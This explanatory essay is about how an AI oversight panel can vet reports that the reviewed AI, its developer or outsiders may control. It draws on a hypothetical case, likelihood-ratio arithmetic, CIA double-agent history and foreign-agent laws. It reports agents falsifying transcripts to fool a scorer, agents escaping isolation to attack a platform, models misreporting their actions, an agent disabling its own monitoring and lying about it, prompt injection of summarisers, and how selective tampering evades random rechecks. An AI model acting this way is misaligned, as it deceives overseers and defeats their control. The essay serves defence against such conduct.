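# How an oversight body can keep independent judgment when the AI it reviews may shape its information

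## What makes an information channel hostile

An oversight body is a group with authority to approve, restrict or stop an AI system, such as a regulator, a parliamentary committee, a company board or a safety panel inside a laboratory. Its members rarely test the system themselves. They base their decisions on reports, summaries, advice, and press and public reaction. In late September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a voluntary White House pledge that included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. If the companies keep the pledge, oversight bodies will have more outside reports to read and will need a way to judge how far to trust them.

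A channel is any route by which information reaches the body. It becomes hostile, or "controlled", when a party with a stake in the decision chooses what comes through it without the body knowing. A developer's own safety case is one-sided but not controlled, because the panel knows whose argument it is reading and can discount it. An evaluator who misreads a log does not make the channel controlled either, because nobody chose the error. The concern is a document that carries the evaluator's name but whose contents someone else decided.

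### One finding on its way to a vote

In a hypothetical case, a panel of seven must decide whether a company may deploy an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own using software tools. In 12 of 400 test tasks, the agent went beyond what its instructions allowed, and in 3 of those 12 it then reported that it had stayed within bounds. The panel needs to know about those 3 cases more than anything else in the file.

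Problems can begin in the test log, the record of what the system did. Someone, or the system under review itself, could falsify it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, read about 1,300 agent transcripts after an incident at OpenAI. Roughly 7% of them contained places where the agent had altered the record of its own actions, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often for ordinary technical reasons. Even a complete, accurate log will mislead if the system behaves better under test than in use. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

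At OpenAI, an automated monitor reviews internal coding agents' work about 30 minutes after they do it, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). By then a colleague may already have accepted the code.

The evaluator now has to choose which of the 12 cases to describe in its report. Evaluators told NPR that no common standard governs what such reports include. So the report might give "12 out-of-scope actions in 400 tasks (3%)" and omit the three false accounts, even though every sentence in it is true. A short deadline can also keep problems out of a report, whether or not anyone intends it, because testers find less in less time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the company's Astra model and got four. Under the standard that SecureBio follows,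 an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more.

The report is long, so the panel's staff have a language model condense it. The summary says "Scope adherence was 97%," which gives the same result as a rate of compliance instead of a rate of violations. METR had a worse version of this problem in its own investigation. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so staff had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its write-up did not make clear that an agent's act had been plainly malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident under investigation. METR did not catch it lying but wrote that it could not rule that out.

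When a coding agent hands over its work with its own account of what it did and why, human reviewers also tend to go along with the stated intent. Help Net Security reports this, citing an analysis by researchers at Oxford and the organisation SaferAI.

Staff then write a two-page briefing, with the full report as an annex, stating that "the agent follows instructions reliably, in line with comparable systems." Members could receive it the night before they meet, and a correction the week after. At the meeting, the chair might ask whether anyone sees a reason for delay, rather than whether anyone sees sufficient reason to approve. A member who finds the annex difficult might ask an AI assistant to explain it. Three false accounts have now been summarized as 3%, then 97%, then "reliably", without anyone having to write anything false.

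### Who could be in control

The reviewed system has the most direct influence on the log, because the log records its behaviour, and it also controls what it reports about its work. It has more influence if the same model, or a closely related one, writes the summary or answers members' questions. The system does not need a plan to distort this information. It may slant its reports simply because slanted reports scored well in training.

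A developer can shape the information later in the channel, by deciding when testers get access and for how long, which data they see and sometimes what they may publish. For the investigation just described, OpenAI set the period under study, supplied the data and kept the right to redact non-public information. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI also twice invited the investigators back to look at more data. The arrangement seems to have worked tolerably well, but protecting trade secrets is an ordinary reason to redact, and a developer with something to hide would give the same reason.

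The remaining possibility is an outsider who has tampered with the system, or with the model that summarises its test results. Language models take in instructions and documents as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a document can change what a model writes about it. The security company Gray Swan has measured how often such attacks succeed, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an Nvidia model. A panel that does not know which model wrote its summary does not know how vulnerable that model is. Outsiders also differ in what they want. A foreign intelligence service may want the panel to approve a system that the service can already steer, while a commercial rival would prefer a refusal.

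Repeating an evaluation reduces honest error but does not correct a controlled channel. An honest evaluator flags some harmless actions and misses some harmful ones. When another tester repeats the work with fresh tasks, the mistakes fall in different places, so the average of several attempts is closer to the truth than most single attempts. A controlled channel gives the same answer however many times the work is repeated.

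Honest errors do not always cancel. Help Net Security describes how code written by agents accumulates until it serves as both the model for the agent's next task and the reviewer's idea of what is normal. A blind spot shared by the agent and the reviewer will survive any number of retests. But a shared blind spot falls on tasks regardless of their effect on the vote, while a controller can alter the three tasks that would decide it and leave the other 397 of the 400 untouched. Someone who rechecked 20 tasks at random would miss all three about 86% of the time.

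### What a report is worth

A report is informative only to the extent that its contents depend on the facts. If the panel would have received the same two pages whether the system was dangerous or harmless, those pages provide no information about which it is, however distinguished their author.

The likelihood ratio measures this. For a favourable report, it is the probability of getting that report if the system is safe, divided by the probability of getting it if the system is unsafe. A ratio of 1 means the report carries no information. In a hypothetical example, an honest channel reports "safe" for 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, so its ratio is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5. After such a report, a panel that began at even odds would put the chance that the system is safe at about 90%.

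A controlled channel delivers "safe" every time, which makes its ratio 1. The panel usually cannot tell which sort of channel it has. Write *c* for the chance of control, and the ratio for a "safe" report becomes

[(1 − *c*) × 0.95 + *c*] / [(1 − *c*) × 0.10 + *c*]

With *c* at 20% this is 0.96 / 0.28, or 3.4. With *c* at 50% it is 0.975 / 0.55, or 1.8.

| Chance of control | Ratio of a "safe" report | Chance of safety afterwards, from even odds | Ratio of an "unsafe" report |
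|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 | 90% | 18 |
| 5% | 6.6 | 87% | 18 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 77% | 18 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 64% | 18 |

Even a 5% chance of control lowers the report's ratio by nearly a third. An honest test that passed about 5% of unsafe systems instead of 10% would make up that loss. At a 20% chance of control, no test could restore the ratio to 9.5, because the ratio for a "safe" report can't exceed 1/*c*, which is then 5, even if the evaluator is flawless. If the panel starts from the 20% row and has money for one improvement, halving the rate at which the honest test passes unsafe systems would raise the ratio from 3.4 to 4.0, while halving the chance of control would raise it to 5.0.

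The last column is constant because a controller who wants approval never sends an "unsafe" verdict, so any "unsafe" report must have come through an honest channel. An honest channel delivers that verdict for 90% of unsafe systems and 5% of safe ones, so the report favours danger by a ratio of 18, whatever the chance of control. This is the value of an adverse report, one that goes against the interest of whoever might control the channel. Control does make adverse reports rarer. For an unsafe system, the panel would receive one 90% of the time from a channel it knew to be honest, 72% of the time at a 20% chance of control, and 45% at a 50% chance. The panel should therefore give an adverse report its full weight and be less reassured when none arrives.

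The analysis so far assumes that whoever controls the channel always wants approval. A rival might instead always send "unsafe". At a 20% chance of such control, the ratio for an "unsafe" report falls to 3.8, while a "safe" report, which now goes against the controller's interest, keeps its ratio of 9.5. A cleverer controller who wants approval could mix in false alarms so that members grow tired of investigating them. If a controlled channel sends "unsafe" half the time regardless of the facts, an "unsafe" report has a ratio of 5.9 at a 20% chance of control. A panel therefore has to identify whose interests a report goes against before calling it adverse.

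These calculations cover a single channel, and adding more channels helps only where no single party can steer them all. They also don't settle how sure the panel must be before it approves. The least reliable number is *c*, which the panel can estimate only by its own judgment. Evidence from 2026 bears on one part of that estimate, the chance that the AI system itself controls the channel.

### What happened in 2026

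The best evidence on whether an AI system could persuade people comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released as a preprint in June, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did. The AI systems moved it 4.6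 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate test, the AI raised about 15p more from each participant's £1 bonus than the canvassers did.

Volume seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters they had specially coached. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up. This result is most relevant to the panel member who asks an assistant to explain the annex.

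The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, a different situation from that of officials who have a file and several weeks to read it. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 five to ten months later, but this fading gives little protection to a panel that votes within days of its briefing. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the persuasion of human auditors as a possible danger, but none of their experiments tested it.

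In the incident that METR investigated, AI systems tampered with evidence for a different reason. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing mark anyway. METR concluded that the break-in seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. Agents also altered transcripts, and wherever METR saw them reason about doing so, they were trying to fool the scorer rather than a human reader. The scorer never made the check they were trying to get around. The alterations METR found were small and obvious trials, though it noted that subtler ones would have been harder to find.

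That record contains no sign of agents trying to mislead an oversight body. This is only partly reassuring, because a panel that relied on those transcripts would still have had falsified entries in its evidence.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which relies partly on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and in some of them did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it described its work to users. Jain also told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not name the evaluations,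 as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out, so outsiders cannot tell how large the decline was.

In this case, though, the report was adverse. OpenAI announced that its own product had failed, at a commercial cost, so by the arithmetic above the announcement deserves close to full weight (a little less if OpenAI gains from a reputation for caution). Good news about the successor is harder to weigh. OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Fakti.bg reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then had the lowest rate of "reward hacking" (gaming the score instead of doing the task) in Gray Swan's comparison, at 0.8% against 62.8% for the worst model. But reward hacking is a different fault from misreporting,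 and we would expect a low rate both from a better-behaved model and from one that has become better at recognising tests.

One news search found no documented case of an AI system covertly steering the body that oversees it. The closest was an October 2026 episode in which an OpenAI agent weakened the monitoring of its own work and gave its user a false answer about it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports. The search is weak evidence that no such case has occurred, since a successful one would not make the news. The incidents that did come to light are somewhat better evidence. They left plenty of traces, and Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for METR, judges that current systems are still relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers. He nevertheless advises treating their transcripts, their stated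 reasoning and everything else they produce as untrusted input. Misconduct may also be getting harder to detect. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties AISI has tracked that allow overseers to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

Experiments and incidents have shown that AI systems can misreport their own actions, alter records, and change ordinary people's minds in 15 minutes. The claim that a system would combine these abilities to win a panel's approval is an inference. A panel doesn't need to settle that question before taking precautions, because developers and outsiders already have a motive to influence the panel, and largely the same precautions work against them.

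### Institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux, a scholar of AI law and governance, calls the general approach "institutionalised distrust". He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that citizens can trust a democracy because its institutions are built on distrust of office-holders. Democracies hold regular elections, separate powers and let courts overrule ministers. Laux applies the same reasoning to the people who oversee AI. He argues that overseers fail because they lack the competence to judge the system or because they have the wrong incentives, and that designers of oversight should expect both.

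He proposes six principles. *Justification* requires an institution to give reasons for its arrangements, ideally with test results showing that its human overseers catch the problems they are meant to catch. *Periodical mandates* rotate auditors so that none comes to depend on a developer for repeat business. *Collective decisions* are made by several people because one person might be biased or corrupt. *Limited competence* divides official power, which lawyers call "competence", among institutions that can check one another. *Justiciability and accountability* let those harmed by a decision challenge it. The sixth principle is *transparency*.

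Laux acknowledges that the principles conflict. An auditor who must rotate out has less time to become good at the job, so Laux suggests combining rotation with a minimum level of skill. Groups can amplify their members' errors as well as correct them. He also doubts that two overseers judge much better than one, since two opinions are too few to average, so he would add a third.

He writes about overseers who make mistakes or have the wrong motives, but a controlled channel can mislead overseers who have neither fault. The seven panel members may be able, honest and independent of one another. If they have all read the same two-page briefing, their discussion will correct the mistakes each made in reading it, but it won't supply the three cases missing from the briefing.

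## Vetting sources with the methods of counterintelligence

In the hypothetical case, the evaluator still has the three false accounts in its files. A staff member could find them by asking who made the original observation behind each claim in the briefing, and who has handled the account since. Intelligence services ask the same questions about their spies' reports, because a rival service may have caught a spy and begun choosing what he passes on. Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and blocking such operations. The CIA has made serious mistakes both by trusting doubtful sources and by doubting good ones, and an oversight body can learn from both.

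### The provenance register

The provenance of a claim is the recorded chain of who or what produced, selected, summarised and passed on the information behind it. A provenance register is a table of these chains, with one row for each claim the decision depends on.

Staff begin with the draft decision and list every statement that would change the vote if it were false, which might reduce a 200-page report to eight or ten claims. They trace each claim back from briefing to summary to report to worksheet, until they reach the person or instrument that made the original observation. If the trail stops at a document that cites no source, they enter "none found". They then list every person and piece of software that handled the claim, and mark each point where the reviewed system, its developer or an AI tool from the same developer could have changed it, even if nothing suggests that they did.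 Finally, they compare the wording of the claim with the observation.

Here are three rows for the panel of seven.

| Claim in the briefing | Original observation | Who handled it afterwards | Where the system, the developer or its AI tools could have changed it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The agent follows instructions reliably" | Logs of 400 test tasks, with 12 out-of-scope actions | Developer, evaluator, language model, panel staff | The agent could write to its own log. The developer sent the evaluator its copy. The developer's model wrote the summary. | Doubtful. The evaluator's worksheet lists 3 false accounts that its report omits. |
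| "In line with comparable systems" | None found. The evaluator copied the comparison from the developer's slides. | Developer, evaluator, language model, panel staff | The developer chose which systems to compare. Its model wrote the summary. | Unsupported. Staff must delete it or attribute it to the developer. |
| "Company staff can halt the agent within five minutes" | One drill, which the panel's engineer watched and timed | Engineer, panel staff | The developer chose the day and the task. | Sound for that drill only. |

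The three false accounts were found because someone asked for the worksheet behind the number 12. The claim about comparable systems appeared to be the evaluator's finding but came from the developer. The drill is limited evidence, but a person who works for the panel saw it happen.

Real evaluations would get marks too. For example, METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident would get one because a model involved in the incident read most of the transcripts.

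The register should also include what members pick up informally. Godson and Wirtz point out in *Strategic Denial and Deception* that deception often works better when the information seems incidental, for example when a diplomat or a business traveller learns something "by accident". If a friendly engineer at a conference tells a panel member that the agent "has been rock solid in the pilot", that remark is a report, and it needs a row in the register if it is going to affect the vote.

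All this takes staff time, and it depends on evaluators handing over their worksheets. If an evaluator refuses, staff should record the refusal in the register. The register is worthless if staff fill it in with the developer's AI assistant. It also can't detect a falsehood at the start of the chain, such as a log the agent altered before anyone copied it, because every later step may be honest. The panel then has to judge the source itself, which is where the CIA went wrong.

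### Moscow's double agents

Aldrich Ames, an officer in the CIA's Soviet division, spied for the KGB from April 1985 until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he admitted in court that he had betrayed "virtually all Soviet agents" known to him who worked for the CIA and other services. At least nine people died as a result. He also told Moscow how the CIA handled its spies and checked that they were genuine. The KGB could then replace the lost spies with its own people, or force captured ones to work for it, and decide what Washington heard from them.

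Time's *The CIA* explains that a service gives its double agent real secrets to hand over, which intelligence officers call "feed", so that the other side comes to trust him and later accepts false ones. The CIA gave Moscow so much feed that KGB officers won promotions for collecting it. An American government board, whose papers the National Security Archive has described, had the job of processing feed for double agents to deliver. After Ames's betrayal, the KGB ran at least half a dozen double agents of its own, who mixed true and false information.

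According to Cornwell (1995), in *Bogus reports to White House heap new shame on CIA*, the CIA put some of what the double agents supplied into "blue border" reports, top-secret papers hand-delivered to the president. The CIA discovered the ruse in 1991, according to Time, and the reports continued after that.

In March 1995, Frederick Hitz, the CIA's inspector general, told an audience at Harvard Law School that the coming damage assessment would make them sick, according to The Harvard Crimson's *CIA Investigator Predicts More Ames Fallout*. John Deutch, who became the agency's director that year, published the main findings in October. In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, Deutch (1995) wrote that he was most troubled by the CIA's failure to tell its readers that some of its most sensitive reports came from people it knew or suspected were controlled by the KGB.

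In December, the CIA director said the agency had sent policymakers 35 reports from known double agents without proper disclosure, and 60 more from sources it only suspected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Gives New Details on Damage Done by Ames*. Three of the 95 went to the president. A month earlier, Senator Arlen Specter, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had said that 11 reports went to presidents, including one to Bill Clinton shortly before he took office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Linked to at Least 35 Suspect Reports*.

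CIA rules already allowed officers to pass on information from a double agent if the report clearly stated that its source was a double agent or otherwise questionable. Most of the breaches came from a single chief reports officer in the Soviet division. Specter raised the count for one officer from 16 to 27. The agency's analysts relied on reports officers to describe sources, so an analyst who wanted to know how far to trust a report had to ask the person sending it out. The chief reports officer's successors continued to omit the warnings, which suggests that the problem lay in the arrangement as well as the man.

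According to Time, one officer justified this by saying that the feed was still accurate and valuable. Officers thought they had screened out the disinformation, and feared that a warning would distract readers from good intelligence. The Pentagon's weapons-buying staff also kept pressing them for raw material on Soviet arms.

Thomas Powers offers a darker explanation in *The CIA*, arguing that the agency wanted to hide the loss of its best spies. If the flow of secrets had stopped, the president would have asked why. Powers acknowledges that Deutch and Hitz had no proof of this that would stand up in court, and the three former directors whom Hitz wanted held accountable replied that nobody had told them the material was tainted. The problem is the same under each explanation, because the officer describing the source was better off if the source was good, whether he was sincere, under pressure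 or hiding something.

### The dispute over the harm

Specter, then running for president, first claimed that Soviet disinformation had led the United States to waste billions of dollars on weapons. The theory was that Moscow had exaggerated its strength and the Pentagon had bought equipment to match.

There is little evidence for this. Deutch concluded that the effect on weapons programmes ranged from negligible to "measurable but only on the margin". He said the reports could have influenced programmes costing billions, but that the real cost was hard to determine and probably confined to a few cases. He also found no major instance in which Moscow had manoeuvred arms-control negotiators into a concession they would otherwise have refused. Larry Combest, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, saw no evidence that the information was false, and thought the KGB had supplied genuine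 material to make its double agents credible. Specter later cited a defence official's figure of about $200 million for purchases that the Pentagon had sped up.

The F-22 fighter, the critics' main example of waste, fits the theory badly. The Air Force had started on it before Ames began spying, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Spies' Lies*, and Donald Yockey, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer in the late 1980s, said he relied more on military intelligence than on the CIA. Powers adds that frightening the Americans into an arms race would have been a strange aim for the Soviet Union, because the arms race was bankrupting it.

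But the reassurance has gaps too. Specter and his vice-chairman, Bob Kerrey, replied that the CIA had not fully reviewed all the reports, and that the State Department had taken no part in the survey of readers. Much of the denial came from people who had made the purchases and did not want to look fooled. A Pentagon review found no purchase or policy that the tainted reports alone had shaped, but that is a demanding test, because hardly any large decision rests on one kind of source. Reports can also influence what decision-makers take for granted without deciding any particular vote. According to Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996), Deutch told Congress that the material had played "a substantial role in shaping the debate" about Russian strength.

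Specter's figure of billions was probably a large exaggeration. The true figure is unknown, partly because investigators had to reconstruct years later who had relied on which report. A register of the reports behind each decision, compiled before the decision was made, would have given them a starting point.

### Rules for an oversight body

*The people who run a source should not vet it.* Deutch's remedy was to have analysts and counterintelligence officers help check a source from the beginning, and to set up a separate review of sensitive reports under the National Intelligence Council, which serves all the American intelligence agencies. He also stopped rewarding officers mainly for the number of spies they recruited. These changes show what the CIA thought had gone wrong, but they aren't evidence that the remedy worked, because Deutch announced it in the month of the scandal.

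On an oversight body, the person who runs the source is usually the staff member who negotiates access with the developer, chases late documents and has to keep the relationship pleasant. A colleague who has no dealings with the developer should fill in the "status" column instead, and should report directly to the chair. The negotiator will know things that the vetter doesn't, such as which engineer grew evasive and when, and should put these in writing for the vetter. A body with only three staff can borrow a vetter from another regulator. Oversight bodies should not count on punishment to keep people honest, since 11 of the 12 officers whom Hitz held responsible had retired before Deutch could discipline them.

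*A warning about a doubtful source stays with every report from that source.* The CIA had this rule, but officers left the warnings off, and when they began to attach them, readers sometimes removed them. In 1993 the CIA sent the Pentagon a report on Russian air defences with a clear warning about its source. Air Force officials thought the report would help them argue for the F-22, and they cut the warning from the summary they sent to Deutch, then a senior Pentagon official, according to Time.

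A warning on a cover sheet is easy to lose, so staff should write it into the claim: "According to logs that the agent was able to alter, it exceeded its instructions in 12 of 400 tasks." A language model asked to shorten that sentence may still drop the warning, so someone has to compare the final briefing with the register, line by line, before members receive it. The warning should also give the reason for doubt, because members will soon stop noticing the word "unverified" if it appears in every paragraph.

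Sometimes a full description would expose the source, such as an employee reporting on his own company. Staff can then leave out his name and job but still state what kind of access he has and who might be able to influence him.

*Accurate material does not prove independence.* The officer who defended the feed as accurate missed this. Much of it may well have been accurate, but feed wins trust by being accurate, and the British used it the same way against Germany in their Double-Cross operation in the Second World War. Combest's defence of the CIA has the same weakness. If the KGB was sending true reports to build up its agents' credentials, it presumably meant to use those credentials.

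Accurate information is evidence that an evaluator is independent only if a controlled evaluator would have been less likely to supply it. Suppose the panel puts the chance that someone controls its evaluator at 20%, and the evaluator then supplies 50 facts that all check out. If a controlled evaluator would have supplied the same harmless facts, the chance of control is still 20%. Now suppose the evaluator volunteers something that hurts the developer, which an honest evaluator would do nine times in ten and a controlled one once in ten. The chance of control falls to just under 3%, and a later "safe" report from that evaluator has a likelihood ratio of 7.7 instead of 3.4.

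So the vetter should ask what the suspected controller would have lost by letting the panel have this information. A developer loses nothing by sharing logs of 388 tasks in which its AI behaved well. Even a damaging disclosure isn't conclusive. A controller will give up something valuable if it expects more in return, which is why the CIA gave away real secrets for years.

*The panel can test an evaluator's access with questions whose answers the panel already knows.* Suppose the evaluator believes that it has the agent's complete logs. The panel's engineer watched the shutdown drill, so staff can ask the evaluator to find it in the logs and describe what the agent did in the drill's second minute. If the evaluator can't find the drill, someone has given it a filtered copy, and the evaluator may not have known.

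The same method can test candour. Suppose the panel has five customer complaints about the agent, and the developer doesn't know the panel has them. The panel asks the developer for a list of the past year's incidents. If the developer conceals half of its incidents at random, the list will omit at least one of the five about 97% of the time. If it conceals one in ten, it will be caught about 41% of the time. If it conceals only a single disastrous incident, it will pass unless that incident is among the five.

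These tests depend on secrecy. Ames gave Moscow the CIA's methods for validating its spies, so the KGB could prepare its double agents to pass. An oversight body that uses the same control questions every year, or stores them where the developer's software can read them, gives the AI a similar chance to prepare.

A source may also bargain to avoid a test. In 1987 a KGB officer named Aleksandr Zhomov offered to sell the CIA the story of how Moscow had caught the agency's spies. He supplied fake documents that attributed the losses to good surveillance and luck, which helped to protect Ames. He then promised to identify false defectors in advance, on condition that the CIA treat them as genuine, or the KGB would realise he had talked. The CIA accepted, and its Moscow station spent its time on the fakes until Zhomov took his payment and disappeared in 1990. A developer may have a decent reason,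 such as protecting a trade secret, for asking a panel not to check something. The panel should still record the request in the register and keep the status "doubtful" for whatever it agreed not to check.

### Angleton, Nosenko and the cost of suspicion

The CIA made the opposite mistake a generation before Ames was caught. James Angleton, its long-serving head of counterintelligence, put great faith in Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961. *A Fixation on Moles* (Royden, 2011) describes how Angleton came to believe, through Golitsyn, that the KGB had penetrated the CIA at high levels and was using what it learned to run false agents against the agency. He searched for the traitor for years.

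The best-known victim was Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, who first approached the CIA in 1962 and defected in 1964. CIA officers suspected that Moscow had sent him and confined him for more than three years without charge. The agency eventually accepted him as genuine and employed him as a consultant, though some former officers never agreed. It would be unfair to blame Angleton alone. An internal CIA study of the affair, which became known as the "Monster Plot", stressed that the agency did not act as a single body in making the decisions about Nosenko.

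The case against Nosenko shows how suspicion can become immune to evidence. A memo of March 1964 described the intelligence he had brought as "practically nil", and the officers handling him took this as a sign that he was a plant. A later review called that description wrong and added that nobody had consulted the three people in the clandestine service who had the background to judge his information. His defection had newly exposed 37 officers of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm. But people who believed in a master plot reasoned that the better his information was, the bigger the deception it must be meant to prepare.

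The affair may also have harmed the CIA's other efforts to recruit and run spies against the Soviet Union. The CIA study did not examine this in depth for lack of time, and the people consulted for it disagreed about it.

Angleton's theory was reasonable. From 1985, a Soviet spy inside the CIA helped Moscow run false agents against it, much as Angleton had feared. Deutch found that the agency had neglected counterintelligence by then. That neglect may have been a reaction to Angleton, although Deutch's statement doesn't make the connection. An oversight body can likewise reasonably suspect that an AI system is deceiving its testers, but it goes wrong if no result could change its mind.

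It can check for this by having members write down three estimates before they open a report: how likely they think control is now, how likely they would think it after a favourable report, and how likely after an adverse one. The present estimate has to be a weighted average of the two later ones, so they cannot both be higher. Suppose the panel that starts with a 20% chance of control and even odds that the system is safe assumes that a controller would always send "safe". A favourable report should then raise the chance of control to 32%, and an adverse one should lower it to zero. A member whose suspicion would rise either way is reasoning as Nosenko's accusers did, and the chair should ask what evidence would reassure that member.

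It also helps to record how often the vetter's suspicions prove correct. Suppose the vetter has marked 40 claims over two years as having an even chance of being altered, and later checks by people with no connection to the source find that 4 were. An even chance implies about 20, so the vetter is too suspicious. A committed sceptic can always reply that someone controlled the checks too, so the panel and the vetter should agree beforehand on which check would settle the matter. Each "doubtful" entry in the register also needs a date by which someone must either resolve it or justify it again. Nosenko's confinement lasted years partly because nothing forced his accusers to reach a conclusion.

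Other signs are that colleagues accept a vetter's judgments on faith or are afraid to disagree. *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors* (Robarge, 2009) quotes a former colleague who compared Angleton to the Delphic oracle, because officers seldom claimed to understand his pronouncements but "accepted on faith anyway". A vetter who cannot explain a doubt to the panel in plain terms should not be able to exclude a source because of it. Disagreement also has to be safe. *Remembering Richards J Heuer* reports that Heuer, a CIA officer who later wrote a well-known book on the psychology of intelligence analysis, feared that his position on Nosenko would block his promotion and considered leaving the agency.

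Too much suspicion also biases the panel's decisions. If members put the chance of control at 90%, a "safe" report has a ratio of about 1.1 and barely changes their minds, while an "unsafe" report keeps its full ratio of 18. They will refuse nearly every system, including some that would have done some good, and honest evaluators will have little reason to keep working for a panel that ignores their favourable reports.

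## Requiring advisors and witnesses to disclose whom they speak for

An oversight body can require advisors and witnesses to declare their connections before it hears them, which leaves its vetters less to find out for themselves about who is behind each claim. Governments require similar declarations from people who try to influence politics for a foreign state. The United States has done so since 1938, with mixed results. For a body that reviews AI, the declaration would cover who pays an advisor and which AI systems drafted or summarised the advisor's text.

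### How foreign-agent laws work

The U.S. Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) allows people to work for foreign interests but requires them to disclose it. According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a person must register if they act at the order, request or direction of a "foreign principal" and, in the United States, engage in political activity, work as a publicist or political consultant, raise or hand out money, or represent the principal before government officials. The principal can be a government, a political party, a company or almost anyone else abroad.

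The agent must register within ten days of agreeing to act, and before starting work. He describes the principal and the terms of the agreement, pays $305 for each principal, and updates the filing every six months. Colleagues who help him must file their own short forms, unless they do only clerical work. The department publishes the filings in a searchable database. The agent must also put a conspicuous label on material he distributes for the principal, so that readers can learn where it came from without searching the database. If he testifies for the principal before a congressional committee, he must give it a copy of his latest registration statement.

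He must keep his contracts, correspondence and bank records until three years after his registration ends, and the department and the FBI may inspect them. These inspections matter because the department doesn't vouch for a filing by accepting it.

A wilful violation of the Foreign Agents Registration Act carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Failing to label material can bring six months in prison and a $5,000 fine. Wilfulness is a demanding standard because prosecutors have to show that the accused knew the law prohibited the conduct, according to Danilewitz, Chakravarty and colleagues (2026) in *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*, a review by the law firm Saul Ewing.

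Many people are exempt, including diplomats, lawyers representing a client in court, academics who stay out of politics, and businesses engaged in ordinary trade. Lobbyists registered under a separate lobbying law are exempt too, unless a foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary. Anyone who claims an exemption has to show that it applies.

Australia's 2018 scheme is narrower. It covers work for foreign governments, foreign political parties, and the people and organisations related to them (Parliament of Australia, 2024). Former cabinet ministers and recently departed politicians, political staff and senior officials have extra duties, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The department's head can also issue a "transparency notice", a public finding that a person or organisation is related to a foreign government.

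The United Kingdom's scheme, in force since July 2025, has two tiers, as the Home Office's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* explains. Anyone a foreign power instructs to carry out political influence in the UK must register under the lower tier. The enhanced tier also covers activity outside politics, but only for foreign powers and organisations the government has specified, which at launch were from Russia and Iran. People have 28 days to register under the lower tier and 10 under the enhanced tier, which also requires them to register before they begin. The maximum prison sentence is two years for the lower tier and five for the enhanced tier, according to the Home Office's *What is the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*. An informal exchange of favours can count as an agreement.

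Canada opened its foreign influence registry on 4 August 2026. People must register within 14 days of making an arrangement with a foreign principal to influence a Canadian political or governmental process. Western Standard's *Foreign influence registry receives only 30 filings* reports that an independent commissioner can impose penalties of up to C$1 million and refer serious cases to the police.

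| Scheme | Whose influence people must declare | What the public can see | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1938 | Governments, parties, companies and most people abroad | Filings in a searchable database | Long periods of weak enforcement |
| Australia, 2018 | Governments, parties, and related people and organisations | A register and transparency notices | Few registrations and little enforcement by 2024 |
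| United Kingdom, 2025 | Any foreign power, with stricter rules for specified ones | Political influence entries, with exceptions | 11 public entries by 5 March 2026 |
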